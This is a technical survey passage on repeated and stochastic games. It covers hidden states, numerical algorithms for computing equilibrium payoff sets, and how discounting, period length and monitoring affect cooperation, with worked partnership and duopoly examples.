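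The words "almost all" also matter. Suppose the state alternates at rate 1 between one in which only player 1 can make an effort and one in which only player 2 can. Effort lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both always make an effort, the player who can do so in the starting state gets (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0 in the limit, which is his minmax payoff. V has an interior in both states. But at any δ below 1, his loss from effort comes slightly too early and his payoff is below zero, so the only PPE has no effort at all. If the benefit to the other player is even slightly above 2, the folk theorem holds.

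State changes also provide weaker evidence of players' actions than in the patient limit. Consider a prisoners' dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays zero, and a player who defects against a cooperator gains an extra G. The players see only the state, which changes at rate γ and then reveals the actions just taken. Defecting gains (1 − δ)G today. The other player discovers it with probability (1 − δ)γ, and can then lower the defector's continuation payoff by at most 1. If G is greater than γ, shortening the periods never makes cooperation possible, even though the game passes Hörner and colleagues' joint test of signals and next states. In slow games, players therefore have to detect defections from the signals within each state.

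Considering only PPE can also exclude more equilibrium payoffs here than in a repeated game with a folk theorem. Pęski and Wiseman construct a slow game in which an equilibrium in private strategies makes everyone better off than any PPE.

V is easier to compute in some models of competition. Suppose each firm can become inactive, which gives it its minmax payoff of zero and never hurts its rivals. Suppose also that each firm's technology depends only on its own choices and on market conditions that no firm can affect. V(ω) then contains every feasible vector that gives each firm at least zero. To find the feasible vectors, the analyst solves

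c(ω) = max over a of [λ·u(ω, a) + Σ γ(ω′|ω, a) c(ω′)] / [1 + γ(ω, a)]

for each direction λ, and keeps the vectors v with λ·v ≤ c(ω).

### States that nobody sees

Suppose players see one another's actions and a public signal about the state, but not the state itself. Firms that draw on the same oil field, for example, might know how much each has extracted without knowing how much is left. If players start with the same belief about the state, they update it in the same way. They can then treat this shared belief as the state of a new game, one that everyone can see. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the theorems for finitely many states no longer apply.

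*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) shows that convergence can then fail. Its two-player example has 13 states and four actions for each player, and the players always know their current payoffs. For one choice of parameters, the set of equilibrium payoff vectors is the square [0.25, 0.35]² at some discount factors and [0.65, 0.75]² at others. Both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1, so no selection of one equilibrium payoff vector for each δ converges as δ approaches 1.

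The example centres on a waiting game in which one player gets 0 in each period and the other gets 1, until the first player jumps. If conditions are safe, the players then swap roles, but if they are dangerous, he gets 0 forever. In each period that he waits, a favourable signal arrives with probability α and lowers the probability of danger from q to αq. Otherwise, he learns that conditions are dangerous, and q returns to 1. Starting from q = 1 with α = 0.1, it takes an average of 10 periods to reach q = 0.1, 110 to reach 0.01, and 1,110 to reach 0.001.

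For a patient player, the best probability of danger at which to jump is about √((1 − δ)/(1 − α)), but only the values 1, α, α² and so on are available. At some discount factors one of these is almost exactly right, and at others all of them are much too high or too low. The loss from waiting and from failed jumps goes to zero in both cases as δ approaches 1. The division of payoffs, however, depends on the ratio of the two players' losses:

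player 1's payoff ≈ (player 2's loss) / (player 1's loss + player 2's loss).

If the players have slightly different values of α, some discount factors suit player 1 and others suit player 2. When both values of α are about 1/10,000, player 1's payoff keeps moving between about 1/6 or less and about 5/6 or more as the discount factor changes.

In the full example, the players first choose between A and B. If both choose A, they get 0.3 each forever, and if both choose B, they get 0.7 each. If they choose differently, they play the waiting game, which is worth v to the player who chose B and 1 − v to the other. When v is well below 0.3, A is better whatever the other player does, so both get 0.3. When v is well above 0.3, B is better, so both get 0.7. In every period, each player can also raise or lower the other's payoff by 0.05 without affecting their own, which turns the payoff points (0.3,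 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) into squares.

Public random draws, mediators and small changes in payoffs don't restore convergence here, and both squares have an interior. This makes the example much stronger than the examples with observed states.

### When hidden states do little harm

The waiting game has absorbing states, so a single failed jump has a permanent effect. Better results are possible when the effects of the past fade. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) proves that two-player zero-sum games with hidden states have a uniform value under a Doeblin condition, a standard requirement that the starting state's influence on a random process fade over time.

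For games that aren't zero-sum, Yamamoto's *Stochastic games with hidden states* gives a folk theorem when actions are observed. His *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known* (2017) extends the analysis to hidden actions. Hidden actions are harder to analyse because a player who deviates or randomises knows something about the state that the others don't, so beliefs become private and the players no longer have a common state variable.

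Yamamoto's folk theorem uses the following conditions:

1. Each player's realised payoff depends only on her own action and the public signal.
2. In every state and after every action profile, every combination of signal and next state has positive probability. A weaker condition is also enough.
3. The signals satisfy versions of individual and pairwise full rank that apply across states, so that they can distinguish changes in the state from changes in actions.

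The third condition can require many signals. In Yamamoto's example, two firms each choose among three output levels while demand is in a boom or a slump. This gives 18 combinations of state and outputs, and the 36 possible price pairs are enough to make the signal distributions for these combinations linearly independent.

Under these conditions, patient players can approximate every feasible and individually rational payoff vector with public strategies. These strategies form an ex-post equilibrium, meaning they remain a Nash equilibrium whatever the players believe about the initial state.

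Yamamoto constructs them by dividing the game into long blocks. In each block, players act as if they shared some fixed belief, even if their true beliefs differ. They lose little by doing this because their true initial beliefs have less and less influence on later beliefs. In the example, demand stays the same with probability 0.8. Without signals, the beliefs of two players who started out certain of opposite states would differ by only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, after ten periods. Yamamoto proves that beliefs also converge at a geometric rate when players see signals, as long as they follow pure strategies.

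Acting on the wrong belief still leaves small gains from deviating, especially early in a block. Transfers between players can't always remove these gains in the directions that maximise or minimise one player's payoff, so there the players must destroy a little value instead. Since the gains shrink as beliefs converge, this loss is small enough to keep the continuation payoffs inside the target set.

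If the state is unknown but never changes, players can eventually learn it from the signals. Fudenberg and Yamamoto studied this case in 2010, using strategies that remain an equilibrium after every public history, even if the players then learn the state. A payoff vector needs an entry for each player in each possible state. Suppose the partners with separate reports don't know whether a shirking partner's report is good with probability 0.6 or 0.75. A transfer of 20/3 after a bad report costs a shirker an extra 2 on average in the first case and 1 in the second. The gain from shirking is 1, so the transfer deters it in both cases, and the partners don't need to agree on how likely each case is. As Yamamoto explains, rewards and punishments in the distant future can also depend on the state the players have learned by then, which is impossible when a hidden state keeps changing.

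### States that only one player sees

PPE is not enough when a player has private information that persists, such as a firm's own production cost. A public strategy can't depend on this cost, although the firm's best action usually does. The cost also affects the firm's expected future profits, so a single continuation payoff after each public history doesn't capture its incentives. Cole and Kocherlakota (2001), in *Dynamic Games with Hidden Actions and Hidden States*, let each player's action depend on the public history and her current private state, but not on the rest of her private history. Their recursion replaces each continuation payoff with a function that gives the player's payoff in each possible private state, and it tracks what the others believe about that state. This restores a version of self-generation, but it requires computing sets of functions for every possible belief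 and finds only some of the sequential equilibria. If players can communicate, they may be able to make their private states public by reporting them. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015) showed how to reward truthful reports under certain assumptions, such as that private information is independent across players and affects only the payoff of the player who has it.

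## Computing payoff sets numerically when players are not very patient

Analysts can't always choose a high discount factor δ, because the players' situation may determine it. For example, *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) points out that δ may be the probability that the same players will meet again. To find the payoffs at the actual δ, an analyst can start with the set of all feasible payoffs and have a computer apply the operator B repeatedly. Most of the methods below cover only pure strategies and assume a public random draw, which makes every payoff set convex.

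### Repeating the generation step

The partnership is simple enough to follow by hand if the partners always act alike and don't randomise. Each set is then a segment of equal payoffs from 0 to some number b. If both partners work today, each can get at most b after a good signal, and must get at least (1 − δ)/(0.3δ) less after a bad one. As long as b is large enough to allow this drop, the next round gives

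b′ = (1 − δ) × 5/3 + δb.

The iteration starts at b = 2, and each round multiplies the distance from 5/3 by δ. Getting within 0.001 of 5/3 takes 56 rounds at δ = 0.9 and about 580 at δ = 0.99. The method is therefore slowest when players are very patient, but in that case the limit set is the better tool.

If b is too small to allow the drop, the partners can only shirk. Each round then multiplies b by δ, and the set shrinks to zero. Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017), in *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, warn that a slightly lower discount factor can destroy all cooperation in this way, which makes the calculation sensitive to small numerical errors. At δ = 0.666, a program that stops when b changes by less than 0.01 stops after seven rounds and reports a payoff of 1.69. But deterring shirking requires a drop of 1.672, and b falls below this in the eleventh round, so the correct answer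 is zero.

### Bounds from outside and inside

When the players can act differently, the payoff sets have two or more dimensions. A computer can store a convex set as a list of half-spaces or as a list of corners. *Computing Supergame Equilibria* (Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin, 2003) uses both for games in which players see one another's actions.

Their outer approximation uses half-spaces. The analyst chooses a list of directions, and for each direction λ the computer stores only the highest weighted payoff c(λ) in the current set W. To find the new value for λ, it solves a linear program for each action profile a. The program chooses a continuation vector w to maximise

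λ·[(1 − δ) u(a) + δw]

subject to

- μ·w ≤ c(μ) for every direction μ on the list,
- (1 − δ) u_i(a) + δw_i ≥ (1 − δ) × (i's best payoff today against a₋ᵢ) + δ × (i's lowest payoff in W), for every player i.

The second condition assumes that the other players respond to a deviation with the continuation payoffs that are worst for the deviator. The highest value over all profiles becomes the new c(λ). With 72 directions and 225 action profiles, each round requires 16,200 linear programs. A notebook by Coleman and Sargent demonstrates a public implementation on a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

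Approximating with half-spaces can only make the set too large, so the final set contains every pure-strategy equilibrium payoff. The inner approximation instead starts with a self-generating set, solves the same kind of linear programs, and keeps only the points it finds and their weighted averages. Every payoff in the resulting set is an equilibrium payoff.

The true set lies between the inner and outer approximations, so if every point of the outer set is within 0.01 of the inner set, each approximation is within 0.01 of the true set. For partners who act alike at δ = 0.9, twenty outer rounds lower b from 2 to 1.707, and twenty inner rounds raise it from 1.6 to 1.659. The true value is 1.667.

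The inner step also detects the error at δ = 0.666. Judd and colleagues suggest starting it with a slightly shrunken version of the outer set. Shrinking 1.69 by 2% gives about 1.65, which is too small to allow a drop of 1.672, so the smaller set isn't self-generating.

Running more rounds doesn't remove the error that comes from using too few directions. Abreu and Sannikov (2012), in *An Algorithm for Two-Player Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, estimate that L directions approximate a circle of radius R with an error of about Rπ²/(2L²). For R = 3 and L = 72, this error is about 0.003, even if the program runs until successive sets differ by less than 0.0001.

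The shrunken set can also fail the test when it contains only equilibrium payoffs. In an example by Abreu and Sannikov with δ = 0.6, the equilibrium payoffs form a thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (440, 490) and (490, 440). To reach (440, 490), the players choose actions that pay (400, 530) today, although player 1 could gain 700 by deviating. Deviating leaves him with 0 from then on, so a promised continuation payoff of 700 × 0.4/0.6, or about 467, is enough to stop him. Shrinking the triangle by 2% toward the average of its corners raises his lowest payoff to 6.2, which weakens the punishment. He now needs a promise of about 473, which leaves less for player 2. With continuation payoffs from the shrunken triangle, player 2 can get at most 482.6, but the triangle includes a payoff of 486.4 for player 2, so it isn't self-generating.

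Abreu and Sannikov solve this problem by applying the operator several times before checking. If the sets from the first m rounds together cover the starting set, their union is self-generating, because the payoffs in each round use continuation payoffs from the round before. In the example, the procedure converges after 31 rounds, in less than a tenth of a second.

### A faster method for two players who see each other's actions

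Storing every corner exactly soon becomes impractical. With |A| action profiles, B can produce up to |A|ⁿ⁺¹ corners after n rounds, which is about 4.2 million for four profiles and ten rounds. Abreu and Sannikov (2014) avoid this by showing that very few continuation vectors can lead to a corner of the equilibrium set.

Suppose an action profile a and a continuation vector w produce a corner v. Since v is a weighted average of u(a) and w, it lies on the line between them. If both players strictly prefer to follow a, they can replace w with a vector slightly closer to v. This produces another equilibrium payoff vector, v′, which is slightly closer to u(a) than v is. But then v lies between v′ and w, so it isn't a corner. The only exception is when v, w and u(a) are equal, which means the players repeat a forever.

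In every other case, at least one player is indifferent between following a and deviating. If it is player 1, w₁ must equal the lowest continuation payoff that stops him from deviating, so the continuation vector lies on a vertical line through the set of possible continuation payoffs. Because the set is convex, the line crosses its boundary at no more than two points, or runs along an edge with two endpoints. Player 2's condition gives a horizontal line and at most two more points. Each action profile therefore needs at most four continuation vectors, however many corners the current set has.

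The algorithm keeps only these vectors in each round. Abreu and Sannikov prove that this never discards an equilibrium payoff. A proof is needed because the argument for keeping only these vectors applies to the final set, not to the larger sets in earlier rounds. Their sets always contain the equilibrium set and are never larger than the sets from B, so they also converge to the equilibrium set. The final set has at most 3|A| corners. If the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, the sets become empty after finitely many rounds.

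They compared their program with that of Judd and colleagues on a duopoly with 15 output levels per firm and δ = 0.8:

| Stopping tolerance | Judd and colleagues | Abreu and Sannikov |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 48 rounds, 6 min 51 s | 8 rounds, 0.34 s |
| 2⁻⁵² | 260 rounds, 32 min 16 s | 26 rounds, 1.09 s |

The programs are written in different languages, so the times are only a rough guide, but a factor of more than 1,000 is too large for the difference in language to matter much.

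The short list of corners can also lead to an exact solution. Once the program identifies which corners and actions produce each corner, the analyst can write these relations as equations and solve them. In a duopoly with three output levels and δ = 0.4, player 1's lowest equilibrium payoff is exactly (3573 − √12520729)/80, or about 0.43. His minmax payoff is 0, so at this discount factor player 2 can't credibly push his payoff that low. (Abreu and Sannikov put his minmax payoff at 1, but their payoff table gives 0.) The analyst can also use a formula like this to see how equilibrium payoffs respond to small changes in costs or demand.

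### States and more than two players

In a stochastic game, the algorithm stores one payoff set for each state and updates all the sets in every round. Yeltekin and colleagues extend the outer and inner approximations to games with observed actions in which the current state and actions determine the next state. A deviation may lead to a different state, so the incentive condition must use the deviator's lowest payoff in that state. They also compute sample paths of play that support a given payoff and use them to study how firms in an oligopoly invest in capacity.

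Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"*, apply the idea of tracking only a few continuation vectors to stochastic games. If no incentive condition binds in a state, the best continuation payoffs in direction λ are the best payoffs in that direction from the next state. Their algorithm can then solve for these payoffs directly instead of approaching them round by round.

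One of their examples has two states, left and right, with a prisoner's dilemma in each and δ = 2/3. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 in the left state and 3 in the right one, and the game then stays in the same state with probability 1/3. If the players always cooperate, their payoffs solve

v(left) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × [v(left) + 2v(right)]/3,

v(right) = 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × [2v(left) + v(right)]/3.

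The solution gives the highest equal payoffs, 19/11 and 25/11. To favour player 1, the players should first let him defect in the right state. When their actions differ, the game stays in the same state with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and staying longer in the state with higher payoffs is better. The program computes both payoff sets in 0.37 seconds.

With three players, the payoff set may have infinitely many corners. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov give an example with one state and δ = 1/2, in which the only possible payoffs along the equilibrium path are (4, 4, 4), (8, 8, 0) and the rearrangements of (8, 8, 0). Each round adds twelve corners, which cluster around points such as (5.62, 6.62, 3). Their three-player program therefore uses half-spaces, but it adds and drops directions as it runs. In a contribution game with three players and two states, it takes about 3 seconds, while their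 version of the method by Judd and colleagues takes 3 minutes 38 seconds. It found the exact number of faces, nine, in three of five runs.

They also used their programs to study three people with random incomes who share risk at δ = 0.6. If two of them sign a contract to insure each other fully, the lowest joint payoff that the third person can hold the pair to rises from about 0.81 to 1.04. The pair then has less to lose and is less willing to help the third person, so the group's best attainable payoffs fall. This effect does not appear in the patient limit, because very patient players could share risk almost perfectly with or without the contract.

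Iterating on sets also avoids having to find an equilibrium first, which can be hard. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) proves that finding one equilibrium in Markov strategies is PPAD-complete for two-player discounted games in which only one player acts in each state. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player one-shot game is in the same difficulty class.

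### Noisy public signals

When players see only a noisy signal, they can't reserve the worst continuation payoffs for deviators, because bad signals also come when everyone complies. The computer has to choose a separate continuation vector for each signal. In *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, Karabegovic does this for two players who use pure strategies and can't pay each other. Each round has four steps:

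1. Convert the current set from corners to half-spaces.
2. For each action profile, add the incentive conditions and find all combinations of continuation vectors that satisfy them.
3. Compute the payoffs that these combinations produce.
4. Combine the results for all profiles, take the convex hull, and list its corners.

Her first example has the same expected payoffs as the partnership, but the good signal has probability 2/3 if both work, 1/2 if one works and 1/4 if neither does. At δ = 0.9, the program needed about 64 hours to reach round 17 because the number of corners grows fast. She added an option, borrowed from mapmaking, that removes corners that have little effect on the outline. This cut the time to about ten minutes, and the program converged in round 44. For δ of 0.8 or less, only the one-shot equilibrium remains.

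The second example is a duopoly with three output levels and four signals. At δ = 0.9, the payoff set converges in round 23 and fills almost the whole feasible and individually rational set. At δ = 1/2 or below, only the one-shot equilibrium remains.

The result is an upper bound only if the program runs without the shortcut. Karabegovic describes it as an upper bound because the program stops after finitely many rounds, but the shortcut removes corners from a convex set, which makes the set smaller and may exclude some equilibrium payoffs. The program does not compute an inner approximation. It handles at most three actions per player and works efficiently with up to four signals.

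The score program for patient players can provide a better starting point, because M contains every PPE payoff at every δ. In Karabegovic's first example, both partners will work only if each loses 6, measured in today's payoffs, after a bad signal. Bad signals come a third of the time, so the punishments reduce each partner's payoff by 2 on average, which cancels the entire benefit of cooperation. The partners do better by taking turns. For pure strategies, M is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12/7, 2/7) and (2/7, 12/7), which covers about 27% of the set her program starts from.

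### When players can pay each other

Computing the payoff set is much simpler when players can pay each other, as Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*. In their model, risk-neutral players can make voluntary payments to each other or give money away at the start of every period, and everyone sees the payments. The players may see one another's actions or only a noisy signal of them.

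For each starting state, the highest total payoff U and each player's lowest payoff v̲_i then determine the set of PPE payoffs. The set consists of all vectors that give each player at least v̲_i and sum to at most U. Payments at the start can divide the total in any of these ways, because a player would rather pay than receive v̲_i. With n players, the computer only has to find n + 1 numbers per state.

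Suppose the partners in the running example can make such payments and use pure strategies. Each partner's lowest payoff is 0, so the whole set depends on U:

- If δ is below 5/8, U is 0 and both partners shirk.
- If δ is at least 5/8 but below 2/3, U is 2. One partner works, and the other pays her more after a good signal than after a bad one.
- If δ is at least 2/3, U is 10/3 and both work.

Payments don't raise the total above 10/3, because a bad signal still doesn't show who shirked. But one partner can now receive the whole total, whereas without payments neither can get more than 25/11.

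Equilibria can also be much simpler. Along the equilibrium path, the players' actions depend only on the current state. If someone refuses to make a payment, the players use a punishment profile for one period, the punished player pays a fine, and play returns to normal. (If she refuses to pay the fine, the punishment starts again.)

Payments can also make up for differences in temptation. In a prisoner's dilemma by Goldlücke and Kranz with observed actions, mutual cooperation pays (4, 2) and mutual defection pays (0, 1). Player 1 can get 5 by defecting against a cooperator, and player 2 can get 6. Without payments, cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.2 for player 1 but δ ≥ 0.8 for player 2. With payments, only the sum of the two conditions matters:

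4 + 2 ≥ (1 − δ)(5 + 6) + δ(0 + 1).

This holds whenever δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, player 1 pays player 2 an amount of 3 after each period of cooperation.

The computer can approximate U and the lowest payoffs from above and below. If the bounds are tight enough to rule out most action profiles, it can then check every remaining combination and find the exact values. When players observe each other's actions, each step uses a simple formula instead of a linear program. If the players can't pay each other or are risk-averse, the result is still an upper bound on their payoffs.

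### Limited memory and learning

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, ask which equilibria learning algorithms reach. They assume that players remember only the last L public signals, and they treat this list as the state of a finite game. Approximate PPE with this memory are the same as approximate equilibria in Markov strategies, though two possible signals and L = 10 already give 2,047 states. Each player chooses a nearly optimal strategy given her beliefs about the others, tests those beliefs against what she sees, and replaces them if they fail. She sometimes also replaces beliefs that pass, but less often when her payoff is high, so the worst-off player is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. When all players explore by the same rule, learning favours equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible, and a longer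 memory never lowers the players' estimate of this payoff. In a repeated duopoly with patient firms, long memories and accurate signals, the learning parameters can be chosen so that every stable outcome is collusive. If the firms are identical, their profits can come close to the monopoly level. The procedure requires firms to know the model and restart the game together to collect data, and it selects among equilibria instead of computing the whole payoff set.

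### Choosing a method

| Players | Monitoring | States | Payments | Method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Actions observed | No | No | Abreu and Sannikov | Misses payoffs that require randomised actions |
| Any number | Actions observed | No | No | Judd and colleagues, with both approximations | Too few directions make the outer set too large, or the inner approximation can't start |
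| Two or three | Actions observed | Yes | No | Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov | With three players, infinitely many corners may rule out an exact answer |
| Any number | Actions observed | Yes, with no randomness in transitions | No | Yeltekin and colleagues | Running time grows quickly with players, states and actions |
| Two | Noisy public signal | No | No | Karabegovic, starting from M | Corners multiply, and removing them may exclude equilibrium payoffs |
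| Any number | Either | Either | Yes | Goldlücke and Kranz | Overstates payoffs if players can't pay or are averse to risk |
| Three or more, or any number with states | Noisy public signal | Either | No | Outer and inner linear programs with a continuation vector for each signal and next state | Programs may become too large, leaving only the upper bound from the game with payments |

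## Judging whether the patient limit says anything about a real case

In the patient limit, the players' discount factor δ approaches 1 while each period's signal stays equally informative. In practice, δ is often close to 1 because the players act frequently. Two firms that adjust their prices every hour barely discount the next period, but they also learn little about each other from an hour of sales. An analyst who applies the patient limit to such firms may predict cooperation that no equilibrium supports.

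### Lower interest rates and shorter periods

Let Δ be the length of a period and r the discount rate per unit of time, so that δ = e^(−rΔ). Then δ approaches 1 if either r or Δ falls. The two changes are equivalent when players see each other's actions, but not when signals are noisy, as Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed. A lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation. When the interest rate is already low, shortening the period over which actions stay fixed reduces them, and so does reporting accumulated information sooner. (The slow games of Pęski and Wiseman also have ever shorter periods, but each period's signal there stays equally informative.)

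The partnership shows why. Suppose the partners always act alike and respond to some signals by risking a switch to permanent shirking, as in tolerant grim trigger. Let P be the probability of such a signal when both work, and Q its probability when one shirks. The earlier formula for the best payoff then becomes

v = 2 − P/(Q − P).

The drop in continuation payoffs needed to deter shirking, (1 − δ)/[δ(Q − P)], can't exceed v, because permanent shirking pays zero. The rule therefore works only if (Q − P)v is at least (1 − δ)/δ, or

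2Q − 3P ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For short periods, the right side is approximately rΔ. Whether cooperation survives depends on how fast P and Q change as Δ shrinks.

### News that arrives at random times

Wolitzky adapts Pearce and colleagues' analysis to this partnership. Suppose first that the news is bad, such as a customer's complaint, and arrives at random, at rate 1 per unit of time if both partners work and at rate 4 otherwise. In a short period, P is about Δ and Q about 4Δ, so the condition becomes 8Δ − 3Δ ≥ rΔ. If r is below 5, then, symmetric cooperation is possible in sufficiently short periods. The payoff approaches 2 − 1/3 = 5/3, the same as in the running example, where a bad signal is also four times as likely if one partner shirks.

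Longer periods can do better if r is low. If the partners fix their actions for one unit of time and then count the complaints, they can choose to punish only when there are four or more. Four or more complaints arrive with probability 0.019 if both work and 0.567 if one shirks, so the payoff is about 1.97. The rule works whenever r is below about 0.73. With very short periods, the partners must react to single complaints, which are weaker evidence, and the payoff falls back to 5/3.

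Now suppose the news is good, such as a new order, and arrives at rate 4 if both work and at rate 1 otherwise. The partners can't reward an order with more than v, because v is already the best symmetric payoff. They can only punish a period without orders, which has probability e^(−4Δ) if both work and e^(−Δ) if one shirks. When periods are short, both probabilities are close to 1, so the partners would punish in almost every period, even when both work. When Δ is below about 0.135, 2Q − 3P is negative and symmetric cooperation is impossible at any discount rate.

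### Continuous noise

Signals are often averages of many small events. Suppose the partners see their average output over the period, which is normally distributed with variance 1/Δ. Its mean is 1 if both work and 0 otherwise. The best rule punishes output below some cutoff.

Shirking lowers the average by √Δ standard deviations, or a tenth of a standard deviation when Δ = 0.01. The condition requires Q to be more than 1.5 times P, and with such a small shift this happens only if the cutoff is far out in the tail. At Δ = 0.01 the best cutoff is about 4.1 standard deviations below the mean, and output falls below it about once in 48,000 periods if both work. As Δ shrinks, these probabilities fall exponentially in 1/Δ, while the gain from shirking for one period falls only in proportion to Δ. For any fixed r, symmetric cooperation therefore cannot be sustained once periods are short enough.

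The table gives the highest discount rate at which both partners can work in a symmetric equilibrium, using the best rule for each signal.

| Length of period | Bad news | Good news | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 3.18 | None | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.74 | None | 0.00014 |
| Limit as periods shrink | 5 | None | None |

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, obtained the same three limits for one long-run player who faces a sequence of short-run opponents. The calculation is similar because the players in that game can also provide incentives only by destroying value. They also found that the result for normal noise holds only if shirking doesn't change the variance.

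For example, suppose shirking doubles the standard deviation of the partners' output, so that extreme values in either direction are evidence of shirking. A signal more than four joint-work standard deviations from the mean has probability 0.00006 if both work and about 0.046 if one shirks. Punishing only after such signals gives a payoff of 1.999, and as periods shrink, the partners can use wider cutoffs and the payoff approaches 2. If shirking instead halves the standard deviation, values close to the mean are the best evidence of shirking, but they are only twice as likely under shirking as under joint work. The payoff then approaches 1.

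To apply these results, an analyst has to know what players see in one period. Fudenberg and Levine note that sales look like random arrivals if a period contains at most one transaction, and like continuous noise if it contains many. Their limit for continuous noise therefore applies when periods are short but much longer than the time between transactions.

### When players can act differently

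Asymmetric play lets players transfer future payoffs between them. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) showed that in two-player games random arrivals can support both transfers and the destruction of value, while continuous noisy signals can support only transfers. These signals can therefore still sustain cooperation if they help identify who deviated.

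Suppose each partner has a separate output record, which grows at an average rate of 1 while that partner works and 0 while that partner shirks. Each partner receives a transfer of 1 from the other for every unit of output on their own record. This cancels the gain from shirking, however short the periods are, and the transfers balance on average when both work.

However, the noise in the records still matters. Over one period a record fluctuates by about √Δ, which moves continuation payoffs by about r√Δ. Near a curved boundary, keeping these payoffs inside the set takes a distance proportional to the square of that movement, r²Δ. The distance available is proportional to 1 − δ, or about rΔ. The ratio is proportional to r, so shortening the periods doesn't help, but lowering r does. Fudenberg and Levine report matching results by Sannikov for games in continuous time, where equilibrium payoffs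 can stay away from efficiency at a fixed r, but under a product structure a folk theorem holds as r approaches zero.

Transfers can't motivate joint work if players see only a joint signal that responds in the same way to each player's deviation. Wolitzky describes a 2007 duopoly model by Sannikov and Skrzypacz in which the price depends on total output and normal noise. As periods shrink, collusion becomes impossible in every PPE. Rahman showed in 2014 that collusion remains possible in more general sequential equilibria, so the restriction to public strategies matters here too.

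### How quickly payoffs approach the limit

Even if the signals stay fixed, an analyst needs to know how close the payoff set is to its limit at, say, δ = 0.95. *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games* (Hörner and Takahashi, 2016) studies this speed of convergence. The curvature argument from the proof of the limit theorem gives a rough estimate.

Suppose we want payoffs near a corner of the limit set M. The self-generating set W inside M must be smooth, so we round off its corner with an arc of radius R. This keeps W at a distance proportional to R from the corner of M. Continuation payoffs move by an amount proportional to 1 − δ, and over that distance the arc curves away from its tangent by about (1 − δ)²/R. To make room for this, W must stay inside M by a further margin of about (1 − δ)/R. Ignoring constants, the total distance from the corner is

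R + (1 − δ)/R,

which is smallest when R = √(1 − δ). The distance is then proportional to √(1 − δ), so raising δ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes it only ten times smaller.

Players can sometimes do much better than this estimate. The partners in the running example reach the corner (5/3, 5/3) exactly at δ = 2/3. But convergence can also be slower, because the estimate assumes that the payments stay bounded. In the earlier game where two players randomise to hold a third close to her minmax payoff, the required payments grow without limit.

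### Patience relative to information

When patience and signals change together, the analyst has to compare how fast each changes. In Wolitzky's summary of Sugaya and Wolitzky's result, a folk theorem holds under conditions close to pairwise full rank if δ approaches 1 faster than a measure of the signals' information approaches zero, and players act in their short-term interest if δ approaches 1 more slowly. These results are not limited to symmetric play or to PPE.

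A signal that is better in the patient limit can be worse at a particular δ. Suppose the partners see each other's actions with probability 0.01 in each period, and otherwise see nothing. The threat of permanent shirking then supports (2, 2) if and only if δ × 0.01 × 2 is at least 1 − δ, which requires δ ≥ 0.98. In the patient limit, this signal is better than the original one, which allows at most 5/3 each. But at δ = 0.9 the original signal still supports 5/3 each, while with the rare one nobody works. A partner who shirks gains 1 today, and no punishment that follows only one time in a hundred can outweigh this at δ = 0.9.

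*Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* generalises this comparison with an order called weighted garbling, in which signals that are informative but rare count in a monitoring structure's favour. Moving to a higher-ranked structure never shrinks the set of limit payoffs that players can sustain from every starting state, provided this set has full dimension. The paper also cites a counterexample by Kim (2019), which shows that in stochastic games at a fixed δ, even replacing a garbled signal with the original need not expand the payoff set.

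### Large groups

Suppose each member of a group of N people gets 2 if everyone works and 0 if everyone shirks. Anyone who shirks gains 1. A separate report on each person is bad with probability 0.1 if that person works and 0.4 if that person shirks. If the members always act alike, only the number of bad reports matters, and the condition 2Q − 3P ≥ (1 − δ)/δ applies again.

Under the rule that requires the least patience, punishment starts when more than a quarter of the reports are bad, although only a tenth are bad on average when everyone works. With two members, everyone can work if δ is at least 0.74. With ten members, δ has to be at least 0.968. With a hundred, δ has to be within about 0.0000004 of 1, because one person's report almost never decides whether the group crosses the threshold. Wolitzky shows more generally that, as the group grows, symmetric cooperation is impossible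 unless 1 − δ falls almost exponentially fast in the number of members.

The problem comes from punishing the whole group together. If members can make visible money payments, each person with a bad report can instead pay 10/3 to the others. As in the two-person case, everyone is willing to pay if δ is at least 5/8, however large the group is.

Individual fines are impossible if the group sees only an aggregate, such as total output. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure how much such a signal depends on one person, using a condition from computer science called differential privacy. For small numbers ε and γ, it requires that, for every event E and every change in one player's action,

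Pr(E after the change) ≤ e^ε × Pr(E before the change) + γ.

For PPE, the consequence is easy to derive. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Changing one's action can then change one's expected continuation payoff by at most e^ε − 1 + γ. Future rewards can therefore outweigh a gain today of at most

δ(e^ε − 1 + γ)/(1 − δ).

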